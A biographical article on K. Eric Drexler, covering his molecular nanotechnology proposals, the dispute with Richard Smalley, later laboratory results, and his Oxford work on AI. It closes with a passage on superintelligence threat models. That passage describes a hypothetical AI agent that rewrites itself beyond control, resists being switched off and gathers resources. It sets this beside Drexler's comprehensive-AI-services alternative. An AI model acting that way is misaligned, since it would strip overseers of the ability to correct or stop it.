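# K. Eric Drexler: from molecular nanotechnology at MIT to AI research at Oxford

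## From space engineering at MIT to Engines of Creation, 1973–1986

K. Eric Drexler (born 1955) is an American engineer who argued in the early 1980s that people could design molecules to work as machine parts, and that the resulting machines could build products with each atom in its planned place. Nanotechnologists still read him for that argument, often to disagree with it. AI researchers know him for his 2019 proposal, made at Oxford, that general intelligence might take the form of a large collection of task-performing services, with no single artificial mind at the centre. *Eric Drexler*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, presents atomically precise manufacturing (his later name for production by molecular machines) as his main work and AI risk as a more recent interest.

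### Space settlements and solar sails

Drexler came to MIT in 1973, strongly impressed by *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the consequences of continued population and industrial growth on a finite planet. In his first year he looked for someone who worked on resources from space and found Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist known for his work on particle storage rings who was now designing settlements in orbit. Drexler joined NASA's summer studies on space settlement in 1975 and 1976. He also worked with O'Neill on a prototype mass driver, an electromagnetic catapult for launching lunar material into space, and helped the L5 Society, a group of space enthusiasts, campaign against the Moon Treaty.

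Most of Drexler's papers from these years are about how to make things. He and Keith Henson wrote one in 1977 on building large structures in orbit by condensing vapour, and another in 1979 on cooling spacecraft with a gas that carries fine solid particles. Both led to patents. Drexler earned a bachelor's degree in interdisciplinary sciences in 1977 and a master's in aerospace engineering in 1979, with a thesis on the design of a high-performance solar sail.

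A solar sail is a mirror pushed by sunlight. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight pushes on a perfect reflector with a force of about nine millionths of a newton per square metre. The sail's acceleration is this force per square metre divided by its mass per square metre. Halving the thickness of a bare film doubles its acceleration, so the best sail is the thinnest metal film that still reflects. Drexler made such films to show that the idea was practical.

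By the late 1970s he was also thinking about molecular-scale machinery. Biographical accounts usually say he discovered Richard Feynman's 1959 talk "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom" in 1979. Drexler told Toumey, whose *Apostolic Succession* (2005) studies Feynman's influence, that he first saw the talk mentioned in *Physics Today* while looking for references for his 1981 paper. The article came out in November 1979, so both accounts could be right about the date, but by his own account he was already working on the paper when he found the talk. He could easily have missed it earlier, since Toumey could trace only seven citations of it in scientific journals before 1980. Drexler and Feynman met once, in 1981, when Feynman's son Carl brought his father to a party at Drexler's apartment. By Drexler's account, they discussed the implications and took the soundness of the basic ideas for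 granted.

### The 1981 paper

Drexler set out his argument in *Molecular Engineering* (1981), a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that he wrote while at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory. Feynman had imagined machines building ever smaller machines, down to the molecular level. Drexler proposed starting with molecules instead. Chipmaking handles atoms in bulk, so the graininess of matter causes defects as devices shrink. Living cells avoid this problem because they assemble their parts from molecules of exactly known structure. Drexler argued that engineers who borrowed the cell's tools would start out past this barrier.

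His route has three steps: design new proteins, make machines out of them, and use those machines to build better machines from other materials.

**Designing proteins.** A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which cells ordinarily use twenty kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. By 1981 chemists could get bacteria to produce new chains that they specified, but they could not predict how a given chain would fold. Most people assumed that chemists would need to make such predictions before they could design proteins.

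Drexler thought this confused a scientist's problem with an engineer's. The scientist has to explain the proteins found in nature. Natural selection preserves a protein if it folds reliably and lasts long enough to be useful to the cell. Extra stability brings no further advantage, so random mutations erode it until the protein is only just stable enough. Selection doesn't favor folding that a chemist could follow either, which is why natural proteins are hard to predict. An engineer can ignore them and choose chains that fold in an obvious way.

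He calculated that a chain of 1,000 amino acids, with twenty choices at each place, has 20^1000 possible sequences, or about 10^1300. Even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, that would leave 10^600 usable proteins, far more than an engineer could exhaust.

The arithmetic doesn't show that a designer could find a good sequence. At a density of one in 10^700, random trials would never hit on one, however many there are. The designer needs rules that lead more or less directly to the good ones. Drexler suggested placing charged groups, water-repelling groups, hydrogen bonds and sulphur bridges so that one fold is clearly favoured. In 1981 the evidence that such rules would work was thin. His best example was an artificial chain of 34 amino acids that successfully interacted with RNA, as it was designed to do.

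For building machines from proteins, Drexler relied on a table that pairs fifteen kinds of machine part with molecules that already do the same job. Collagen serves as a cable, and the bacterial flagellum has a reversible rotary motor. A single chemical bond of the right kind works as a bearing that can carry about a billionth of a newton. Molecular parts could also assemble themselves, as the ribosome, the cell's protein factory, does in a test tube from more than fifty protein molecules with matching surfaces.

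He reasoned that engineers could use such parts to build a manipulator that holds a molecular tool. At ordinary temperatures, a typical structure vibrates by only a modest fraction of the distance between atoms, so the tool could reach a chosen atom. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide in solution until some meet at the right angle with enough energy to react. A manipulator would hold them in position and push them together, a procedure later called mechanosynthesis. The manipulator could also select one of many identical bonds by its position alone, whereas chemists working in solution need indirect methods to single one out.

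Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, so Drexler proposed using them only to build a second generation of machines from compact solids with strong bonds running in all three dimensions. These machines could work in a near vacuum, at high or low temperatures, and handle molecules so reactive that water would destroy them.

In the paper, Drexler considered a cube a tenth of a micrometre on a side, containing about 10^8 atoms, ample for storing a bit or performing a logic operation. A cubic centimetre holds 10^15 such cubes. He thought errors would be tolerable. Some cells copy DNA with only about one mistake in 10^11 units by checking the copies. The final error rate is roughly the initial error rate multiplied by the chance that a check misses a faulty part. If one joint in 100,000 is faulty and inspection misses one fault in a million, about one joint in 10^11 has an undetected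 fault. He also suggested that molecular devices could one day repair tissue damaged by freezing.

How firm is all this? Drexler said openly that he was arguing by analogy and not by proof. Nobody demands a proof that a clock could be made of zirconium, he pointed out, because clocks and zirconium are both familiar. To the objection that evolution would have produced such machines if they were any use, he replied that by the same reasoning the wheel is useless. And he set his critics a task. To deny that advanced molecular machinery is feasible, they had to maintain at least one of these:

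- that protein design will remain infeasible indefinitely;
- that complex machines cannot be made of proteins;
- that protein machines cannot build second-generation machines.

There were many ways to take each step, so he thought only a general principle could rule a step out, and he could not imagine what that principle would be.

This is a good argument that the technology is possible, but it is much weaker as a forecast, because a critic may grant all three points and still doubt that anyone will complete the engineering at an acceptable cost. Drexler warned twice in the paper against underestimating the time and effort. The support is also uneven. Cells routinely make proteins and protein machines, but for the move to dry, rigid machinery he could only appeal to the achievements of organic chemists, who work in flasks. As for originality, Robert Freitas notes in *Nanomedicine, Volume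 I* that earlier writers had suggested using biological molecules as mechanical components, but he credits Drexler with apparently being the first to see that they could be combined into general-purpose machine systems.

### What became of the protein route

The claim about proteins was the most testable part of the paper, and an early test supported it. In 1987 and 1988 William DeGrado and colleagues described alpha-4, a protein they had designed in which four helices pack into a bundle. Drexler drew attention to it in a short 1988 note on his predictions. Nobody could yet predict how natural proteins fold, so design had come before prediction, as he had said it could. Alpha-4 also had the surplus stability that natural proteins lack, taking 22 kilocalories per mole to unfold, against 4 to 9 for natural proteins of similar size. It was an easy case, though, because a bundle of helices is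 about as regular as a protein gets and this one had no task to perform.

Harder cases took much longer. In 2003, David Baker's group at the University of Washington produced a protein with a fold unknown in nature. By 2006, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) could describe the design and manufacture of a new protein as a matter of weeks. Deep learning then sped up progress. From 2020 on, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most natural proteins with high accuracy, and related design programs soon followed. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Baker for computational protein design, and the other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for structure prediction.

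In March 2024, some months before that prize, Drexler wrote in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that the old obstacle was gone. He acknowledged forty years of disappointing progress. In 1981 he had argued that engineers could design proteins without first solving the prediction problem, and DeGrado and Baker showed he was right by doing it. But design became routine only after others had solved prediction, so Drexler was wrong if he expected it to get very far very fast without that. RFdiffusion, a widely used design program from Baker's laboratory, is a prediction network that its makers retrained to generate new structures.

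Researchers have taken the first of his three steps. They can design proteins that fold as intended and, increasingly, do something useful.

Chemists have made a start on molecular machines, mostly with materials other than proteins. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing and synthesising them. *Photochemical Energy Conversion with Artificial Molecular Machines* (2021) describes the award as recognition of four decades of work by engineering-minded chemists. The nearest thing to Drexler's manipulator may be the device in *Site-to-site peptide transport on a molecular platform using a small-molecule robotic arm* (2020), which moves a short chain of amino acids from one place on a molecule to another. It can move the chain only between sites that the chemists built in beforehand, whereas Drexler's manipulator was to carry a choice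 of tools to any point on a workpiece and check the result. No one has built such a manipulator from designed proteins, and the second-generation machinery that was to come from it does not exist. In the 2024 essay, Drexler concedes that this goal is still far off. He expects a long chain of developments, starting with systems of proteins and continuing through several further generations of materials and devices. The 1981 paper had named only one further generation.

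### Engines of Creation

Few people outside chemistry would have heard of these ideas without Drexler's popular 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. Its central device is the assembler. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020), a chemistry paper that credits him with the concept, defines it as a device that guides chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, the book contains the first generic design for one. The assembler has an arm that needs a stream of instructions, as a ribosome needs its RNA tape.

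Marvin Minsky, the MIT pioneer of artificial intelligence who later supervised Drexler's doctorate, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*. He compared long-range forecasting to building a tall, slender tower of reasoning, and praised Drexler for supporting each storey in several ways before adding the next. Terence Monmaney, who reviewed the book for *The New York Times*, said it reminded him of the people who had once promised nuclear power too cheap to meter.

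An assembler handles a few molecules at a time, so a single one would never finish anything large enough to see. In 1986, Drexler proposed solving this by having assemblers build more assemblers. He asked readers to picture one in a bottle of chemicals, copying itself every thousand seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 68 billion assemblers. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth if the chemicals lasted, but Drexler also pointed out that the bottle would run dry long before then.

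In a later chapter on dangers, he considered replicators that could survive outside a container. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could feed on almost anything might outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He called this "gray goo". He explained that it need not be gray or gooey, and that the name was a reminder that something can win an evolutionary contest and still be worthless. He gave the term two paragraphs and a note in the book. *Omni* magazine brought it to a mass readership that November, and it remained associated with him for the rest of his career.

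In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that manufacturing systems that do not copy themselves are simpler and more efficient, so nobody has a reason to do the hard work of building anything like a runaway replicator. In a newspaper article the same month, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the grey goo scenario an "obsolete distraction". He wrote that, given the chance again, he would pick a less catchy name and start from desktop factories, bulky machines with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a printer. He had changed his mind before 2004. Drexler points out that he had already analysed desktop systems in his 1992 technical book, and that even the replicators of 1986 were meant to depend on specially prepared materials.

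Drexler's revised position addresses accidents better than malice, because manufacturers will avoid self-copying machines if they are inefficient, but efficiency matters less to someone who wants a weapon. He accepted that no physical law forbids runaway replication, and said the main danger was what people would deliberately do with the technology as they competed economically and militarily.

In the chapter "Thinking Machines", Drexler treats AI largely as a way to speed up engineering. He separates "technical AI", which deals with the physical world and designs things, from "social AI", which deals with people and might pass Alan Turing's test of imitating one in conversation. A machine could be excellent at engineering and still be very poor at conversation. His leading example is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that devised its own rules of thumb and designed fleets that won a national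 war-gaming tournament. He expects that engineers will use such systems to design better computers and better AI, and that assemblers will eventually let them build brain-like hardware about a million times faster than nerve cells.

Programs like EURISKO led to little. Twenty years later, Drexler admitted that big advances in machine intelligence still required new ideas. Those ideas, when they came, partly undermined his distinction between technical and social AI, since the large language models of the 2020s use the same network to hold conversations and do engineering. Protein design software, however, fits his description of technical AI almost exactly. It has no social abilities but designs physical objects better than people can, and it overcame the first obstacle on his proposed path to molecular machinery.

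### Who named nanotechnology

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used and defined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974, as *The History of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* records. He meant the processing of materials by separating, consolidating and deforming them one atom or one molecule at a time, and did not have molecular machines in mind. Drexler later gave the word a new meaning and made it famous. Many accounts wrongly credit him with coining it in *Engines of Creation*, and he has encouraged them, writing in 2004 that he had introduced the term in that book to describe Feynman's vision of nanomachines.

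Since about 2000, "nanotechnology" has commonly meant any work at the scale of nanometres, while Drexler has continued to use it for building with molecular machines. According to Drexler, researchers who worked on small particles, thin coatings or advanced transistors found that interest in their work multiplied once they called it nanotechnology. When the United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, most of the money went to research of that sort. Much of the later dispute over his ideas, including the one with the chemist Richard Smalley, is hard to follow without distinguishing the two meanings.

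### The Foresight Institute

*Engines of Creation* also contained a political argument. According to Foresight International's review, *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, the book argues that competition and the prospect of benefits will drive technology forward whatever anyone wishes, and that faster progress makes a fatal mistake more likely. It concludes that since nobody can slow the pace, people should get better at looking ahead. In 1986 Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in California to help people look ahead to nanotechnology, by spreading understanding of it and preparing society for its arrival.

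The institute began holding research conferences in 1989, which gave scattered chemists, physicists and computer scientists a place to meet. It reprinted Feynman's talk in a 1992 volume of proceedings. It first awarded its Feynman Prize in 1993, and since 1997 it has given separate annual prizes for theory and experiment. The choice of winners has held up well. Baker and his colleague Brian Kuhlman received one in 2004 for protein design, twenty years before Baker's Nobel, and Stoddart received one in 2007.

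Drexler's role in the institute shrank slowly. The author's note to his *Scientific American* article *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (Drexler, 2001) lists him as the institute's chairman. By early 2005, when Toumey wrote, Drexler chaired only its board of advisors, so he did not leave completely until that year or later.

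## The doctorate, Nanosystems and the dispute over feasibility, 1988–2013

*Engines of Creation* included hardly any calculations for the molecular machines it described, and Drexler spent the next six years working them out. In 1988 he taught a course on the subject at Stanford, and his notes for it grew into a doctoral thesis and then a textbook.

### The MIT doctorate

MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science refused to approve Drexler's plan of study, so he took his doctorate through the Media Lab, which belongs to MIT's School of Architecture and Planning. The library record for his thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), therefore lists the Department of Architecture.

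Marvin Minsky chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, and MIT's record lists no other adviser. A 2004 profile in *Wired*, however, names the organic chemist Rick Danheiser as his thesis adviser. Both could be right if Danheiser oversaw the chemistry while Minsky held the formal post. Minsky later joked, in his talk *Virtual Molecular Reality*, that he had signed Drexler's thesis but Drexler would never have signed one of his.

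Among the chemists, Danheiser supported the thesis, but Julius Rebek, then also at MIT, dismissed it. Rebek had done ambitious molecular design himself, making molecules that copy themselves in solution.

### Nanosystems

Drexler published the expanded thesis in 1992 as *Nanosystems*. The first of its three parts covers physical principles, with chapters on positional uncertainty, errors and damage, energy loss and mechanosynthesis. The second part contains designs for bearings, gears, computers and manufacturing equipment. In the third, Drexler considers how engineers might develop this technology from the chemistry and biochemistry of the time. The Association of American Publishers named *Nanosystems* the best computer science book of the year.

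Nobody could build the machines in *Nanosystems*, so no experiment could test them. Drexler called his method exploratory engineering. He took a device that existing tools could not build, asked whether known physical law allowed it to work, and left wide margins for error wherever knowledge was poor. His model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that rockets could reach space, decades before anyone could build one that did.

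**Thermal error.** The obvious worry about a molecular arm is that heat will shake it off target. Drexler treats the arm as a spring. Heat gives a spring an average energy of ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. A spring of stiffness kₛ displaced by x stores ½kₛx². Setting the average of one equal to the other gives

variance of position = kT / kₛ

At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Suppose the arm holds a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, so a push of a billionth of a newton shifts the part by 0.1 nanometres. The variance in the part's position is then 4.1 × 10⁻²² square metres, and its square root, the typical error, is 0.02 nanometres. That is roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond, which is about 0.15 nanometres. The formula ignores quantum effects, but according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, its result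 is within about 10% of the quantum result near body temperature for displacements above 0.01 nanometres.

The answer depends heavily on stiffness. Where atoms merely touch without bonding, the stiffness is around 0.1 newtons per metre and the typical error rises to 0.2 nanometres, more than a bond length. The chance of a large error is even more sensitive to stiffness. If a step fails whenever the tool strays more than 0.1 nanometres either way along one line, it fails about once in a million tries at 10 newtons per metre and about once in two thousand at 5. This is why Drexler wanted to move from proteins to diamond-like solids.

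**Mechanosynthesis.** Once the tool is in place, it has to form a bond with the workpiece and then detach. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduced one of Drexler's proposed reactions for depositing carbon. A device carries a very reactive carbon-tipped molecule to a strained double bond on the workpiece, and the tip inserts itself into that bond. A double bond still joins the deposited carbon to the tool, so the device twists by 90 degrees to break one half of it and then pulls to break the other.

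Drexler estimated that machines could carry out such steps about a million times a second. Molecules vibrate more than 10¹² times a second, so reactants that a machine holds in the right alignment get at least a million chances to react in each microsecond.

The thermal calculation shows how far an arm of a given stiffness will wander at a given temperature, and that this distance can be small enough for chemistry. Thermal motion therefore doesn't rule out all molecular arms. But the calculation assumes a stiff arm. It doesn't show how to build one, whether a tool in the right place will cause the right reaction, or what any of this would cost.

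The economist Robin Hanson accepts the physics but disputes the conclusions Drexler draws from it. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls *Nanosystems* Drexler's best book and thinks "little in there is likely to be very wrong". But he points out that no one can infer from physical limits how fast engineers will approach them. Drexler's conclusions are equally consistent with technology growing at its present pace for a few more centuries and with growth slowing tenfold and continuing for millennia. Hanson guessed in 2013 that engineers had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, which he took to mean one to three more centuries. Simple extrapolation from his figures gives about 60 to 240 more years.

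Chemists were less generous. Philip Ball, reviewing the book for *Nature* in 1993, argued that chemical methods might reach some of Drexler's aims more directly. By the late 1990s the Foresight Institute's conferences were drawing Nobel laureates, but few of the researchers attending believed in mechanical assemblers. George Whitesides, a Harvard pioneer of molecular self-assembly, told MIT Technology Review for *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise grew. Drexler did not help his case with an angry speech at the November 1998 conference, in which he said there was "no controversy" about who was right because no technical criticism of his work had stood up.

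### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, was at first an admirer. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had got him started in nanotechnology, and he gave a keynote at Foresight's 1997 conference, where he was already voicing doubts. He told Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, that a robot that places atoms needs fingers smaller than the atoms it handles and has to be able to let go of them. He argued that fingers are too fat and too sticky to do this because they are made of atoms.

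Smalley based this on his estimate that a reaction critically involves 10 or 20 nearby atoms, each free to move in three directions. A machine would therefore have to control as many as 60 motions at once. In the same interview he said that a catalyst or enzyme at the fingertip could probably do it.

That concession was gone by September 2001, when *Scientific American* published Smalley's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. According to its subtitle, Drexler's nanometre-scale robots will "never" arrive. Smalley argued that the fingers needed to control a reaction would not fit into the space where it happens, and that the atom being moved would often stick to them. He called both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were impossible. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that fat and sticky fingers are objections to mechanosynthesis and have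 nothing to do with whether a machine can copy itself.

Drexler and several colleagues, among them Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, replied within months. They wrote that many reactions need only two reactants, so a surface can hold one and a single tool the other. They accepted that some tools will stick to some molecules, but saw that as a reason to choose different ones. They also argued that neither problem can be fundamental, because the ribosome already builds proteins by positioning molecules. Finally, they pointed out that Smalley had assumed an assembler would place a billion atoms a second. *Nanosystems* had proposed a million a second, and at Smalley's rate the machines would have overheated and fallen apart in milliseconds.

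Drexler was right on this point. In an ordinary reaction nothing holds each atom separately, because bonds to neighbouring atoms keep it in place. When Drexler pressed the matter in open letters in 2003, deriding "Smalley fingers" that appear in no proposal, Smalley agreed that such fingers would never work and raised a different objection.

Smalley's new argument was better. If assemblers work like enzymes and ribosomes, he asked, where do the enzymes come from, and how does the machine detect a damaged one? He argued that enzymes work in water, so they can't make anything that water destroys, and that living things have never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler had in mind a chemistry that works without water and is as precise as an enzyme, Smalley wanted him to explain it.

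Drexler answered that his factories contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices bring the reactants together, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site imitate the effects of a solvent or catalyst. Keeping molecules apart until they are needed prevents most side reactions. If an arrangement yields the wrong product, the engineer tries another arrangement or chooses a different product to make.

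Smalley thought this exposed the flaw in the proposal. He wrote that a robot arm pushing molecules together would get a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that work reliably could make up anything but "a very, very short list".

Nobody settled that question in 2003. Smalley overstated the need for water. A National Research Council committee later gave the example of the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis, which does not operate in an aqueous environment. But Smalley also asked for a repertoire of tested reactions, and Drexler replied mostly by describing factory design and citing *Nanosystems*. Calculation can make a single reaction plausible, but chemists have to try the reactions to learn how many work.

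Both men were also concerned about public funding. Smalley feared that talk of runaway machines would turn people against nanotechnology. Drexler feared that the country would be unprepared for molecular manufacturing, as he then called his proposal, if people were falsely assured that it was impossible. He ended both of his letters in the exchange by asking for an independent scientific review of it.

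### The 2003 act and the 2006 review

An earlier version of the US nanotechnology bill would have given Drexler a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Congress removed this provision before the bill became law on 3 December 2003, two days after his exchange with Smalley appeared. The final text, which the National Academies reproduce, calls only for a one-time study of whether "molecular self-assembly" is a feasible way to make molecular-scale materials and devices.

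The new wording changed the question, because molecules in self-assembly drift at random and settle where they fit, whereas Drexler had proposed controlling where they go. The committee dealt quickly with the question Congress had asked. It explains in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the National Research Council's review of the national programme, that factories already make membranes and simple sensors by self-assembly. Self-assembly alone cannot correct errors, so the chance of a fatal one grows with the number of parts, and complex products need something more.

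The committee then decided to consider the broader question as well. It had held a workshop in February 2005, where Drexler argued that his goal was feasible. The Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2* reports that one participant, David Berube, put the goal at least 50 years away.

The committee neither refuted nor endorsed Drexler's work, although he has said that the review endorsed its physical principles. The closest the committee came was to remark that his technical arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge", and it named no error in them. It found feasibility hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. To make large objects, the machines would need very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. The committee concluded that the attainable range of reactions,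 error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". *Nanosystems* sets out to calculate these quantities.

The committee placed Drexler's work outside both ordinary science and ordinary engineering, alongside visionary work such as Tsiolkovsky's on spaceflight and studies of space elevators. The comparison is a weak endorsement, since Sputnik reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper and nobody has built a space elevator. The committee also observed that a model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it, and that Drexler's arguments did not yet amount to a research plan.

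The National Academies report recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to something measurable. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* stresses this recommendation, and on this point the institute's reading matches the text better than Drexler's does.

### The roadmap and Radical Abundance

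In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a research organisation that helps to run several US national laboratories, published a roadmap for "productive nanosystems", meaning nanoscale systems that build atomically precise products under programmed control. It was an attempt to supply the missing plan. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007) lists participants from the Oak Ridge, Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest national laboratories. Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield, also took part. He had argued that soft, wet machines like those in cells were more promising than Drexler's rigid ones. The working-group papers in the institute's *Nanotech Roadmap* (2007) cover DNA, proteins, scanning probes and the limits of bottom-up assembly. Diamond-like machinery, the focus of *Nanosystems*, was now one of several possible routes.

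Drexler restated his ideas in 2013 in *Radical Abundance*, a book for general readers. He now called his subject atomically precise manufacturing (APM). "Nanotechnology" had come to suggest both ordinary materials research and, according to a review of the book in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), nanobots in the bloodstream and assemblers mining the asteroids. The change was partly substantive. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the subject, reports that Drexler considers the evidence for the feasibility of APM stronger than that for molecular nanotechnology.

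Much of the book is about why scientists had misjudged him. In Drexler's account, a scientist looks for the one theory that fits all the facts, and a single contrary fact can refute it. An engineer needs only one of many possible designs to work, and can allow for ignorance by making parts stronger or stiffer than they probably need to be. Scientists who treated his designs as predictions therefore asked for the wrong sort of evidence. The distinction is sound, and it helps with thermal error, where a stiffer arm gives more margin. It helps less with Smalley's last objection, because extra stiffness won't fix a tool whose reaction gives the wrong product.

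Drexler's economic argument starts from a scaling rule. If an arm a metre long makes one movement a second, an arm a millionth as long whose tip travels at the same speed makes a million, so each kilogram of machinery can handle a million times as much material. Drexler expected factories hardly bigger than their products, short supply chains, and costs close to those of energy and raw materials. He thought the change could come at "Internet speeds". He argued that with plenty for everyone, nations would have much less reason to fight over resources and markets.

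Hanson agrees about the factories. But he finds no argument that they will arrive suddenly, beyond the fact that finished ones would work fast. He observes that jet aircraft can circle the globe in a day or two, but that never meant the first country to industrialise could conquer the world. He also does not believe that people will feel they have enough. Most economists gave up that idea long ago, and people in countries with less energy or poorer designs would still feel poor compared with those in neighbouring countries. The objection about speed is more damaging, because Drexler's warnings of sudden military imbalance also depend on the factories arriving suddenly.

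### The laboratory record to 2026

The experiments that the 2006 committee asked for have come slowly, though some had already been done when it reported. In 2000 a group drove every step of a simple organic reaction with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp needle over a surface and measures the current between them. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at Illinois had shown how to coat silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and remove chosen atoms with the microscope's current. Australian researchers used that method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal. None of these experiments built anything resembling a machine.

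Chemists working in solution took a different approach. The molecular robotic arm of 2020 carries its cargo only between two built-in sites. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers*, from the same year, applies Drexler's word "assembler" to an armless cluster of soap-like molecules that forms by itself and then produces polymer chains. Chemists can adjust the chains' length by changing the temperature and reaction time, but they don't position anything.

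The work closest to *Nanosystems* is *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), which reverses the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope. Researchers scatter tall molecules over a silicon surface and lower a silicon chip with a flat, hydrogen-coated tip towards them. Each molecule acts both as the needle that images the chip and as the reagent that changes it. The researchers first remove hydrogen from a target spot, leaving silicon atoms with a free bond. They then lower the chip to a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms and draw it back, repeating this from a safe distance until the carbon transfers.

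This is mechanosynthesis in Drexler's sense, and it refutes the claim that a tool can never release what it carries. Smalley's other worry seems stronger. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports that after the same approach and retreat, the tool may either leave its carbon on the chip or keep the carbon and pull silicon off the chip with it. Controlled removal would also be useful to a builder, but only if the builder can choose which of the two happens. The carbon experiments also ran at 4 K, where there is almost no thermal motion, so they don't test Drexler's figures for room temperature. A laboratory microscope moves the chip, whereas Drexler's factories would need enormous numbers of molecular machines to do that job.

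In *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (May 2026), Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues credit Drexler with notable early progress on nanomachines made from precisely placed atoms. They leave open whether such machines are feasible, but find that in the decades since he proposed them there has been "little success in producing working nanomachines of the types originally envisaged". Bradford and colleagues build with DNA, RNA and proteins in water, so they have a stake in how the two approaches compare. Their materials are also close to those Drexler chose in 1981 for his first generation of machines.

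## AI research at Oxford until 2024

Drexler's ties to Oxford go back at least to 2013, when he published *Radical Abundance*, which the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lists among its own books. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI, a research group at Oxford, in 2005. In January 2015 Drexler was an academic visitor at the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). He then became a Senior Research Fellow at FHI. His full title, according to his profile on the Effective Altruism website, was Senior Research Fellow for the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning. By 2018 his business card included the word "philosophy", which he said had surprised him.

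### The move to AI

Drexler describes his move to AI research as a return to an earlier interest. In a talk at the EA Global conference in London in 2018, he recalled discussing AI safety with Marvin Minsky around 1990. Minsky told him to write up his ideas, but Drexler put it off for decades. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) dates his concern about AI to about 1977, when he began to study molecular technology. He also recalls Minsky's observation that a machine with the goal of playing perfect chess might turn the resources of the universe into computers as a step towards that goal, just as an infant learns to speak as a step towards getting a drink of water.

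These are memories from decades later, but the AI chapter of *Engines of Creation* confirms that he was interested in AI by 1986. In 1988 he and the computer scientist Mark Miller published a group of papers on running computer systems as markets, where programs would buy and sell processing time, storage and each other's services. The papers are a forerunner of his Oxford work, because the programs in such a market can do far more together than any one of them could alone, and none is in charge.

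Drexler said in 2018 that for years one could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that the reverse was now true. He did not give this as his reason for switching to AI.

### Intelligence as a collection of services

Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people at most tasks. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and much of the work around it described this explosion as happening within a single agent, an AI system that chooses its actions over time to pursue a goal. Such an agent might rewrite itself until nobody could stop it. Almost any open-ended goal would also give it reasons to resist being switched off and to gather resources.

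In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes how an intelligence explosion could occur without a self-improving agent. He calls his model comprehensive AI services (CAIS). The 210-page report grew out of documents he had circulated among AI safety researchers since December 2016.

He begins by noting that AI systems come from research, which is a collection of separate tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and laying out chips. None of these tasks requires someone who can do everything. If AI will eventually do any human task, it will do these as well. By 2017 programs were already designing some neural networks better than experts could. A senior person at DeepMind told Drexler that another laborious job, choosing the settings that govern a network's training, would need human judgement. Drexler asked whether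 the person took AI seriously. DeepMind then published a paper in which a program did the job better than people.

Automating these tasks speeds up research, and faster research produces better tools for automating the rest. A program that finds a better training method adds it to a shared pool that developers use to build the next program, so no program has to change itself after release. Drexler thinks people miss this possibility because they assume AI works as they do. A person learns and works with the same brain, but developers can train a system first and then run it with its learning switched off.

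In Drexler's account, a collection of narrow AI services can have general ability. Each service performs a task within limits on time and resources. No single service can do everything, but one of them develops new services, so when no existing service can handle a task, the collection builds one that can. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler 2019), the slides for a January workshop, he described the "comprehensive" in CAIS as filling the role of the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

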